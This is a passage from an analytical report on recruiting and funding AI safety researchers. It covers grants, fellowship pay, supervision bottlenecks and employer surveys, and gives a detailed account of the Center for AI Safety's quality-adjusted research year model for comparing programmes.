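Winners of Alignment Project grants include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They and their colleagues will apply their methods to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped develop makes the outcome of training more predictable. None of the four is likely to attend a bootcamp or leave a professorship for a 12-week fellowship, but a grant lets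 such people contribute part of their time while keeping their jobs.

The professors are also staying close to what they already know. This fits Myers's finding that a topic's closeness to scientists' existing work affects their decisions more than the size of the grant does. It also means a funder shouldn't count each professor as a full-time recruit.

Other grants went to organizations already in the field. LawZero, a charity founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop safer systems, won money from the Alignment Project. The AI Safety Fund's recipients include Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, which already worked on AI or biological risks. The fund also paid Morgan State University to compare how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. The established groups may have used their grants to hire newcomers, so the field could have grown even if every recipient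 was already in it.

Professors often use grants to pay students. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (University of Oxford, 2024) describes a grant whose lead researcher is Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning. The money supports the doctoral work of Constantin Venhoff, whose ideas formed the core of the proposal, so the grant trains a researcher as well as paying for research. Venhoff had already chosen the subject when he applied, so the grant may have done more to let him pursue it than to interest him in it.

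Ohio State University's *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025) reports that Sun, a computer scientist, won two grants from the funder's 2025 call, the first that anyone at the university had received from it. One funds a study of AI agents that operate a computer and do harmful things in response to innocent requests. The grants may lead colleagues and students to consider the subject, but they don't establish that Sun would have studied something else without them.

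Grantmakers and people around them believe the effect is large. In the comments on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, one person credits a single grantmaker at Coefficient Giving with funding dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The commenter gives no count and doesn't explain the basis for the claim. Another commenter uses the topics in Open Philanthropy's call to help people who want to move into the field think of experiments to try. Those people might learn from the call without applying, and records of the call would not include them.

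### What the rejected applicants did next

Funders could learn more by tracking the applicants they rejected. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, so it could compare those teams with the 41 it turned down. Suppose that two years later 45 of the funded teams and 20 of the unfunded teams have published alignment research. The difference would be 26 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 7 to 45. Reviewers presumably chose the better proposals, so some of that gap would have existed without the grants. The evaluator would also have to check whether rejected teams had found money elsewhere.

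OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the project's large pool of reviewed proposals as one reason. The money came after those researchers had applied, so it can't have persuaded them to apply. It may still have allowed about 12 more teams, at the average grant, to carry out research they had proposed.

Grants are less useful for changing careers if nobody knows when the next ones will come. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its first 60 projects, it said it would open another round in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to make other academic grants. The AI Safety Fund changed managers after the organisation running it announced its own closure in June 2025. A scientist who spent the spring learning about alignment to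 apply in the summer would have to look elsewhere for funding or return to her old subject.

Funding has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It has also launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new organisations.

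Yet the funder has closed an open call. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its staff explains that it wanted staff to spend their time developing strategy and approaching promising people directly. Headhunting takes far more staff time for each dollar given away. It can reach a scientist who would never have read a call for proposals, but only if the grantmakers know she exists. The open call, which let anyone apply with 300 words, gave newcomers with good ideas and no contacts a better chance.

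### Jobs and pay

A salary removes most of the uncertainty of prizes and grants, and the employer usually also provides colleagues, computing and a manager. Someone with a family and a mortgage may prefer this to a higher but less certain reward.

Fellowships for junior researchers vary widely in pay. MATS pays $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, while OpenAI's 2023 fellowship gave graduate students a stipend of $75,000 for the year. Anthropic currently pays its fellows at a rate of about $200,000 a year. An engineer who would consider safety work for no less than $150,000 a year could therefore join Anthropic's programme but not the other two. Her choice might look like enthusiasm for Anthropic even if she made it mostly because of pay.

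Experienced people cost more. The consultancies in the trial by Schons and colleagues charged $45 to $350 an hour, or $90,000 to $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year, part of which covers the firm's overheads. Even $700,000 is well below the millions that AI companies can pay people to make their systems more capable, according to 80,000 Hours. A charity can't match such offers for more than a handful of people, so it has to look for those who would accept less or who want something else it can provide.

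The UK AI Security Institute recruits by telling applicants about its computing resources, its priority access to leading AI models and its unusual freedom to operate like a start-up inside government. It says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. That is a large number for a field of this size, and it suggests that a public employer can attract people with other options.

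How much the field gained from job offers depends on how many recruits came from other safety teams. Applicant numbers wouldn't show this, because they include people moving between safety jobs as well as newcomers. An employer could show it by publishing each recruit's previous field and the jobs taken by people who declined its offers.

### Moving staff within a company

AI companies can also increase the number of people on safety work without hiring, by reassigning engineers who already know their systems and can start within days. This need not cause the wage increases that Romer described, because other employers don't have to raise pay in response. Outside funders can't do this because they have no product engineers to reassign.

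In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, none of which is alignment research. Security can matter a great deal to AI safety, because someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards. Reliability work mostly keeps a service running, and privacy work protects its users' data.

The distinction greatly affects the totals. Glass.ai estimated that four leading AI companies had a combined 373 full-time safety staff. Adding 150 transferred engineers would raise that figure by 40 per cent without adding anyone to alignment work.

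## What employers and career changers say limits hiring

AI companies can move engineers they already employ onto safety work, but most safety organisations have to hire. Some of these organisations have hundreds of applicants and the money for another researcher, yet don't hire anyone because their senior staff have no time to supervise a newcomer.

### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, charities, think tanks and government bodies, mostly about technical safety. Interviewees said the field was attracting many talented juniors but had too few senior people to guide them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before her mentoring gets worse, and more funding doesn't give her more time. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, typically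 experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute straight away.

Some of the larger organisations did have the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, partly to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was holding the field back. It concluded that this was true mainly of mid-sized organisations. Groups with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, researchers who can run experiments quickly within an established programme. Groups of 10 to 30 had a greater need for Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Few employers wanted Connectors, who start new lines of research, because most small organisations already had a founder with a research vision. A typical request was for 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two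 Connectors.

The shortage of supervisors seems to have spread between the two rounds, which would make sense in a growing field. But MATS chose both samples from its own knowledge of the field, and because it recruits mentors, many of its contacts are likely to be short of them. Teichman also describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, so it doesn't show how many of the 23 mentioned the problem.

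BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They too wanted people who could lead work independently. They would accept a strong record from another field, since few candidates have five years of experience in AI safety, but they expected applicants to have thought seriously about AI risk. BlueDot calls lack of context the biggest barrier for capable outsiders and recommends its own free course as the remedy, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

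Employers in a larger survey were more encouraging to people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several said that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough to get hired for jobs other than technical research. They had the most trouble recruiting chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

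### What the advertised jobs show

Employers may tell an interviewer that they need managers without ever trying to hire one, so job advertisements are a partial check on what they say. Weronika Żurek (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was among the main skills in 1,571 postings (43 per cent), management in 512 (14 per cent), and both in only 148 (4 per cent).

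That low figure is compatible with a shortage of research managers, because one manager can support several researchers. The board had almost ten other research postings for each one that also asked for management, and MATS staff estimated in 2024 that a manager makes room for five to ten additional researchers. The figures don't demonstrate a shortage, though. As Żurek points out, many jobs never appear on the board, especially senior ones.

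Two other counts seem to differ on openings for junior candidates. In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), most advertised jobs were for people with one to four or five to nine years of experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open jobs, collected directly from the hiring systems of eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four were open to people at the start of their careers, while about 32 had explicitly senior titles.

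Part of the difference comes from how junior jobs are defined. 80,000 Hours counts a job that requires four years of experience as junior, but in the snapshot, a job is early-career only if it requires two years or less or has a title such as "intern" or "fellow". Among the 11 jobs in the snapshot that stated a minimum, the median was four years. By either count, someone straight out of a bootcamp has few jobs to apply for.

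None of these counts shows who got the jobs or how long they stayed open. If organisations published how long each vacancy took to fill, funders could see whether managers are harder to find than researchers.

### Fellowships as job trials

A bad hire is especially harmful when supervision is scarce, because the new person takes up supervisors' time that a better hire could have used. The employers MATS interviewed therefore rely on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague whose judgement they trust. They learn more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references don't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

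Fellowships provide this kind of evidence because, over three months, a mentor sees how a fellow chooses problems, how fast she works and whether she can continue without help. In a podcast interview with Jacob Haimes, Ryan Kidd said that MATS alumni had done well with funders partly because leading researchers could vouch for them. He added that the alumni were likely to be strong researchers in any case.

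A fellowship can therefore be useful to the field even if it teaches very little. Suppose employers have ten posts to fill. If they choose from CVs, five of the people they hire turn out well, and if they choose from fellows they have watched at work, eight do. The field gains three productive researchers even though no one has learned anything. The fellowship's funding has paid for recruitment, which an employer would normally count as part of the cost of a job. A funder who expected the fellowship to increase the number of capable people would be disappointed.

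If most of the benefit is selection, there may be cheaper ways to select people. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four to five times as many people, though participants would produce less research. Only three such trials fit into three months, so the estimate presumably also assumes larger groups. Other employers wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A short trial can show whether someone suits a particular team, but it is weaker evidence of how much supervision they will need a year later.

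The employers also wanted mentors to rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as independence, communication and research taste (the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing). This would take little effort, but it would work only if mentors were honest, and mentors who want their fellows to find jobs have the same reason to exaggerate as professors recommending their students.

Fellowships are less useful for jobs building safety measures into AI companies' products. A change that makes a model less harmful must not make it worse at coding or following instructions, and engineers can't practise making such changes outside the companies. According to MATS, the companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers.

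### What another supervisor is worth

Let J be the number of juniors good enough to hire, P the number of funded posts for them, and S the number of supervisors, each of whom can guide k people. The number of juniors at work is the smallest of three quantities:

juniors at work = min(J, P, k × S)

Suppose there are 800 good juniors, 600 posts and 100 supervisors who can each guide five people. Only 500 juniors can work, and training 100 more or funding 100 more posts wouldn't change that. With 20 more supervisors, juniors could fill all 600 posts, and it would again make sense to fund more. In real organisations, supervisors can take on a few more people, so extra juniors would help somewhat, but each would get less guidance.

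One way to raise k is to hire research managers, who take over planning and staff problems while senior researchers continue to direct the science. If three senior researchers each spend 20 hours a week on supervision, at five hours per junior, they can supervise 12 juniors. If a manager takes over two of those five hours, each senior researcher can supervise six juniors instead of four, which brings the total to 18 and gives the manager 36 hours of work a week. A manager who costs $150,000 a year therefore adds $25,000 a year to the cost of each additional junior. The six additional juniors also need salaries, which is a reason to fund managers and junior posts together.

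In 2024 MATS staff credited managers with about half of their team's output. On that basis, a manager who makes five to ten hires possible is worth 2.5 to 5 of those hires, if the organisation could not have hired those people otherwise. Crediting both the manager and the researchers with all of the output would count the same work twice.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026, calls research management a "substantial bottleneck". It says good managers don't have to be great researchers and may have been project managers or executive coaches. People who care about AI safety tend to want to do research themselves, which makes these jobs harder to fill. The article draws on a conversation with Kidd, so it isn't independent of MATS's findings.

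Employers disagree about how much research knowledge a manager needs. In a separate set of interviews in 2026, one participant thought even a strong project manager would struggle without it, while another thought an experienced manager could learn enough in weeks. If managers need a research background, most will have to come from the existing research staff, and each promotion will reduce the amount of research that person does. But if experienced managers can learn enough in weeks, funders can use good salaries, which are pull funding, to recruit from a much larger group.

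Funders can also pay for mentoring. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd writes that mentor applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers who reach jobs grows only 1.25-fold. MATS accepted just 27 per cent of mentor applicants for winter 2026, which suggests that mentors are not the only thing in short supply. Some of those rejected may not have been good enough, in which case training could help, while others may have been good mentors for whom the programme had no room. Kidd thinks the main limits are shortages of training programmes and of founders of new organisations. He runs a training programme and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

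### How experienced people find the field

Someone who has managed engineers for 15 years could relieve the shortage of supervisors sooner than a student could. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety and seven people who ran organisations or matched candidates with jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in technology, law, government and other fields. Most had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people who had struggled may have been more likely to take part.

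Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had attempted. One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews and a work trial. Another, with ten years in product development, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Seven eventually felt they couldn't keep trying. Five had begun to set up their own projects instead.

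Some of these barriers have little to do with ability. Five of the people involved in hiring said that questions about a candidate's values often tested familiarity with the AI safety community, for example by asking which events the candidate had attended or checking whether she knew the vocabulary. A public-health official with more than 20 years' experience said that several people had told her government employees were too rigid for the field, although her work had often involved making decisions on new problems with little information. But some employers' doubts were justified. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

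*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships don't suit experienced people because they are designed for beginners. Someone with an established career would have to leave her job and take a large pay cut for a three-month programme with no promise of work afterwards. The essay suggests that recruiters instead look for people with strong records and invite them to do about a week of reading and then attend a weekend workshop. Those who want to change careers would then get a grant and help finding a job or a co-founder.

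The model is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to identify champion debaters, invited them to two days of talks, and then helped those who were interested apply for positions. The essay doesn't say how many took safety jobs. One sceptical reader replied that a difficult route into the field may usefully select for commitment, though he accepted that family responsibilities could stop even very committed people. He also doubted that recruiters could tell before a workshop who shared the field's aims.

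The workshop and the grant in this plan are both push funding, and neither removes the risk that no job will follow. An employer could remove most of that risk by hiring someone first and then paying them to spend their first month learning about AI safety. But some employers in the 2026 interviews would rather leave a position empty than risk a bad hire, so a funder might have to share the cost when a hire doesn't work out.

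### Whether the field turns away too many people

An incoming MATS fellow argued in late 2025 that many of the 95 per cent of applicants being rejected by the field could do the work, and pointed to mentors who had said publicly that their applicants were highly qualified. In the 2026 interviews, one hiring manager said that each round produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance.

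A good CV doesn't guarantee good research. But even if many applicants are good enough, employers may be right to reject those they have nobody to supervise. The field would still lose people who could have contributed.

The MATS fellow proposed research bounties as a way around the shortage. Senior researchers would publish questions, funders would offer money for answers, and anyone could try to answer them. An experienced mentor replied that judging the answers would take so much time that he expected to produce more research by mentoring fellows. Like prizes, bounties would also favour people who can afford to work unpaid.

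The problem also differs by type of job. Fieldbuilders, who run programmes and recruit people, report from their own networks that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications, but five or fewer from people who meet the basic requirements. More training in operations and management might therefore add staff quickly, while another research course would leave more people waiting for supervision.

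### What AI tools may do to junior jobs

Employers that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work by some point between late 2027 and late 2030. Some teams at leading AI companies said the way they worked had completely changed in three years, as AI agents began to build whole features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could recognise and correct bad code. Juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and others had to rewrite it later.

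AI tools also make research easier to enter. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, discusses how coding agents are reducing the engineering skill that research requires and changing the demand for Iterators. A physicist with good ideas but little programming experience may now be able to run her own experiments, but she may also find it harder to get hired as an assistant because the tools do much of that work. Most of the technical organisations in the 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, though few had wanted to hire one in 2024.

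Employers have no established record of predicting such changes. Their 2024 forecasts of future needs conflicted, and when a reader asked how accurate that year's report had been, Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked. Even so, the forecast is a reason to be careful with training that takes years. A student who takes an introductory course in autumn 2026 and needs four or five years to become a researcher would be looking for work in 2030 or 2031, after the period in which employers expect demand to fall.

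If employers stop hiring juniors, they will have fewer people to promote. Today's scarce supervisors learned by doing research under someone else, and AI tools may not teach judgement as well. MATS therefore recommends training people who can work with increasing independence and eventually mentor others. The need for future supervisors gives funders a reason to keep paying for some junior posts even when an AI agent could do the immediate work more cheaply, as long as each junior has a supervisor with time to teach.

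## A model that puts training, prizes and direct funding in one unit

Interviews with employers show which jobs are hard to fill, but not whether $50,000 would add more research as student stipends or as a prize. Their effects may also come at different times, since a prize could change a scientist's work within a week and a stipend could influence what a student works on five years later. The Center for AI Safety, a charity that has run both student programmes and prizes, commissioned a model to measure their effects in one unit. It published the results in July 2023, describing them as "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict".

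Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship for school pupils, a summer course, a university group and undergraduate stipends. The companion, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), covers a prize, a workshop and a social event for people who already work in machine learning. Both also estimate what a funder would get by paying a researcher directly.

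### The quality-adjusted research year

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of her productivity. Her topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. A year of other research counts as more or less than one QARY, depending on seven factors.

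| Factor | What it measures | Values the Center used |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Time spent on research | 1 for a 2,000-hour year |
| Scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour of this person's work, compared with a research scientist's | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Value of an hour at this skill level, compared with the average in machine learning | About 1 for most participants, 10 for directly funded researchers |
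| Relevance | Value of an hour on this topic, compared with adversarial robustness | From 0 for topics with little bearing on safety to 100 |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Value of later research compared with research now | 20 per cent less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Chance that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

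A scientist-equivalence of 10 means that the Center would give up ten hours of a scientist's work for one hour of a professor's. The model treats scientist-equivalence and ability as fixed for each person, while the other factors can change from year to year. The formula therefore adds up the changing factors over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

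Because the factors multiply, a brilliant professor whose topic is irrelevant to safety produces no QARYs. The Center calculates a programme's benefit as the QARYs its participants produce minus those they would have produced without it, then divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

Unlike the cost per additional researcher, QARYs per $1 million reflect how soon researchers start. If a $40,000 fellowship's only effect is that a scientist starts work on adversarial robustness six months sooner, it buys about half a QARY, or 12.5 per $1 million. If she works on a topic with a relevance of 10 instead, it buys about 125 per $1 million.

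The Center for AI Safety chose this unit instead of estimating how much each programme reduces the risk of catastrophe, because it is easier to find out how many researchers a programme reached and what they now study. But the unit leaves out some useful work. Politicians, lobbyists and military leaders produce no QARYs, whatever they do for safety. Neither do research managers, although any junior researchers they make room for would count.

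### Ten undergraduates and $200,000

The Center for AI Safety introduces the formula with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and retire in 60, so a full career lasts 58 years. The example assumes that they all have average ability, work at their peak throughout and never leave AI, and initially that a year of research is worth the same whenever it happens. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of topics with a relevance of zero.

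Each student is then worth 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and ten are worth 11.6. The programme costs $0.2 million, so its cost-effectiveness is 11.6/0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The result depends heavily on what the students would have done otherwise. If half of them would have studied adversarial robustness anyway, the benefit falls to 5.8 QARYs and the cost-effectiveness to 29. Timing matters even more, because the Center usually discounts future research by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, those 58 years are worth about 2.9 years of research done now, so the whole programme produces about 0.6 QARYs.

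In a similar example for professionals, $100,000 reaches 100 working researchers. Each has a 1 per cent chance of switching from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for 60 years. This yields 0.6 QARYs per researcher, 60 in total and 600 per $1 million. Each undergraduate in the first example yields almost twice as many QARYs but costs 20 times as much to reach.

### The results

The real programmes differ greatly in size. The Atlas Fellowship brought selected high-school students together for ten days and gave them scholarships. MLSS was the Center's summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates. The Center has since replaced it with a course it expects to be more cost-effective. The student group is a composite of several at leading universities. The Center held a social event and a workshop with paper awards at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The Trojan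 Detection Challenge paid people to find faults hidden in neural networks.

The push and pull labels in the table are based on whether the money depends on doing research. The Center doesn't use these labels itself.

| Programme | Push or pull | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | Push | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course (MLSS) | Push | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
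| Funding a PhD student for five years | Pull | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | Push | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for a year | Pull | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | Push | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Pull | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | Mostly pull | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | Neither | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

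Two of the labels are debatable. The stipends are partly pull, because they went to undergraduates connected with research opportunities. PhD funding usually supports both training and research, but here the Center counts only the research students do while funded, which makes it pull.

Push and pull programmes alternate down most of the table. The best push programme is about 70 times as cost-effective as the worst, and the pull programmes vary by even more. A funder could therefore infer little about a proposal's score from knowing only whether it was push or pull.

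The last column can also mislead anyone with a large budget. The social cost $5,200, so spending $1 million would require more than 190 equally good socials. The Center for AI Safety expects socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes, and recommends running several kinds of programme at once.

### Why the stipends and the prize nearly tie

The Center calculated each result in four steps. It started with costs and the number of people, valuing each person as in the simple examples. It then adjusted for the jobs people have or are likely to get, next for their ability and choice of topic, and finally for productivity, people leaving AI and the delay before the research happens. The columns after the cost show QARYs per $1 million.

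| Programme | Cost per person | Costs and numbers | Plus jobs | Plus ability and topic | Plus timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | About $80,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course (MLSS) | About $6,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | About $2,200 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | About $2,100 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | About $300 | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
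| NeurIPS workshop | About $200 | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | About $15 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

For the student programmes, the cost per person can be calculated from the first column of results, where each student is worth 1.16 QARYs. On that basis, the stipends paid for about 24 students, who produced 17 QARYs, or 0.7 each. The prize drew about 200 people, who produced 26 QARYs, or 0.13 each. A student cost more than six times as much as a prize entrant and produced more than five times as many QARYs, so the two programmes produced similar numbers of QARYs per dollar.

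Before the adjustment for timing, the stipends were more than three times as cost-effective as the prize. The adjustment divided the stipends' score by about 50, because most of the students' research was years away, but divided the prize's score by only 14. This left the two nearly tied, and a different discount rate would put one clearly ahead.

Jobs matter because their weights differ so much. The Center for AI Safety expects a new PhD graduate to be worth about 0.67 of a scientist on average. Graduates would average that if, for example, 5 per cent became professors, 16 per cent scientists and 10 per cent engineers. Three quarters of the value would then come from the professors. The prize's score fell at this step because many of its entrants were engineers, who each counted as a tenth of a scientist. The social and the workshop attracted more professors, so their scores roughly doubled.

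Among the student programmes, Atlas did badly mainly because it spent so much per person, while the summer course did too little to change what participants went on to study. Students' assumed ability was similar across the programmes, at about 1.1 for Atlas, 0.9 for the course and 1 for the stipends. A funder could learn more by asking what each place costs and what participants will study afterwards than by asking whether a programme trains people or rewards them.

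### How the model treats prize money

More prize money attracts more people, but every new entrant lowers the others' chances. The Center for AI Safety therefore looks for the point at which the two effects balance:

expected winnings = total awards/number of entrants

The number of entrants depends on the expected winnings. Suppose 100 people would enter a contest for expected winnings of $125 each, and 200 would enter for $500 each. If only 100 entered a contest with $100,000 in awards, each could expect $1,000, so others would join until there were 200 entrants expecting $500 each. Attracting 100 entrants would take only $12,500 in awards, so doubling the number of entrants in this example takes eight times the money.

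This makes the last dollars of a large prize much less productive than the first. The Center tried cutting the workshop's $100,000 awards budget by $75,000. The benefit fell from 360 to 250 QARYs, while the cost fell from $110,000 to $35,000, so the QARYs per $1 million rose from 3,300 to about 7,000. The loss was small partly because some people came to the workshop without submitting a paper, and the Center put the variable cost of the event itself at only about $520.

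The $75,000 still bought 110 QARYs, or nearly 1,500 per $1 million, almost four times the score of the Trojan Detection Challenge. A funder should keep the awards unless it has a better use for the money, in which case it should cut them.

The Center fitted its curves informally to survey answers about attendance at the actual budget, but relied on intuition to estimate the number of entrants at other budgets. The AI Alignment Prize gives reason to doubt such curves, because it paid out more in its last round than in its first but drew far fewer entries. The balancing rule has no term for novelty or prestige.

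The choice of topic has a larger effect than the size of the awards. Trojans, the hidden faults in the challenge, have a relevance of 10. The Center assumed that entrants already spent half their research time on trojans and half on topics worth 0.1, an average of 5.05. After the challenge, scientists, professors and PhD students shift 2 per cent of their research to trojans, but half of that was on trojans already, so the average rises only to 5.15. The engineers don't change topic.

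The Center then imagined a $50,000 prize for work on power aversion, which aims to stop AI systems from seeking power, and gave that topic a relevance of 100. The benefit rose about 19-fold, from 26 to 490 QARYs, although the topic was only ten times as relevant and the awards were $15,000 smaller. If entrants' work starts at the same average relevance of 5.05, moving 2 per cent of it to the new topic raises the average by 1.9 instead of 0.1, which accounts for the difference. But entries on power aversion would be harder to judge than the discovery of a hidden fault, and the model doesn't reduce the benefit to allow for prizes going to the wrong entries.

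### Paying a researcher directly

Funding one scientist for a year costs $500,000 in the model and produces 84 QARYs. This puzzled readers of the student results, who expected a year of work to be worth about one QARY. According to the replies, the Center for AI Safety assumes that she is ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher and that her topic, trojans, is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, and small reductions for productivity and for work that falls later in the year bring this down to 84.

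The doctoral student has the same ability and topic, and gets five years of funding for $250,000. A rough estimate is 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (delay) = 12.5. The full calculation gives 8.7.

A reader who looked through the code reported that every ability setting they could find was one. An ability of one and a relevance of 10 can't produce the published 84, so the extra factor must enter somewhere, but this is hard to check. With average ability, the scientist produces 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and drops below the summer course. The doctoral student drops to 3.5, below Atlas.

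A funder choosing one person can be far more selective than the organisers of a course, so it is reasonable to assume some advantage, but tenfold is a lot to assume before seeing the results. The Center itself cautions that researchers' abilities may turn out to differ by several orders of magnitude, but a funder may not be able to tell them apart in advance. A scientist with a long publication record is easier to judge than a student starting a doctorate.

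Direct funding is also at a disadvantage because the Center stops counting a scientist's work when the money runs out, but follows students and prize entrants for up to 60 years. If the scientist worked on trojans for two more years with other funding, her total would rise to about 205 QARYs, or 410 per $1 million, ahead of both the stipends and the prize. Scientists do sometimes continue like this. Myers found that NIH grant winners kept publishing closer to the funded subject for four to five years.

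His finding matters less for the prize and the workshop, where the Center assumes a small change of topic that lasts many years. At a discount of 20 per cent a year, the first five years account for about two thirds of the value of an endless career. If the change faded after five years, these programmes would lose at most about a third of their long-run benefit, and the workshop would still rank well above the stipends.

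### How good the inputs are

Staff at the Center for AI Safety and people who had run similar programmes supplied most of the numbers. The Center calls these numbers "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and says it often adjusted them afterwards to make them consistent. The Atlas organisers were too busy to discuss theirs, so the Center leaned towards optimistic numbers where it was unsure, but Atlas still came last.

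Relevance is the most important guess. A 10 per cent chance that a researcher moves from a worthless topic to one worth 100 adds ten points of relevance, and so does a 1 per cent chance of moving to one worth 1,000. Reasonable people disagree about such values by a factor of ten or more, and they disagree about the chances too. The Center found that estimates of a programme's benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views. The student group scored 140 and the workshop 3,300, so a disagreement of that size could easily reverse their order if it affected one more than the other.

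Changing other inputs affected the scores less. When the Center multiplied or divided the gap between scientists and other staff, or fixed costs other than labour, by about three, the student programmes' scores generally changed by less than a factor of three. The student group was the exception because it includes current PhD students, whose value depends directly on that gap.

One reader of the Center for AI Safety's results for professionals ran the code for the social and got a benefit of about half a QARY per attendee. This seemed surprisingly high for one evening, especially since anyone who stayed more than five minutes counted as an attendee. The reader also noticed that the calculation appeared to use 400 attendees in one part and about 312 in another.

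The half-year comes from multiplying three numbers. The social raises attendees' average relevance by about 0.05, from 0.206 to 0.257. The average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists, because the professors raise the average. After discounting, the rest of a career is worth a little over four years. The product is just under 0.5. None of the three numbers looks absurd alone, but nobody measured the 0.05. Even if it were ten times too high, the social would still produce 2,900 QARYs per $1 million, because it cost only $5,200. A funder could therefore doubt the 0.05 and still think the social worth holding.

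The Center for AI Safety concedes that asking practitioners about participants' topics is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommends comparing participants' publications before and after a programme with those of similar people who didn't take part. Programmes that select applicants could use those they narrowly rejected as the comparison group, as Thomas-Walters suggested for careers. Organisers of socials and open prizes don't turn anyone away, so they would have to find a comparison group elsewhere, perhaps among people who attended the same conference.

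### Who pays for the later research

The model's programme costs cover what the organiser spends, but not the salaries that participants earn afterwards, whereas the $500,000 for a scientist pays for the research itself. This difference favours the stipends. If the same funder later paid the stipend recipients $1 million in salaries, the 17 QARYs would cost $1.05 million, and the score would fall from 340 to about 16 per $1 million. It also favours the prize and the workshop, because universities and companies pay the scientists who take part.

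Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* makes the same point about training in general. If a company or government hires a researcher whom a charity trained, the charity benefits from her later research without paying for it. But if she applies to that charity for a grant, it has to choose between funding her and funding an established researcher. So whether the score of 340 is realistic for a charity depends on how many of its students other employers will pay.

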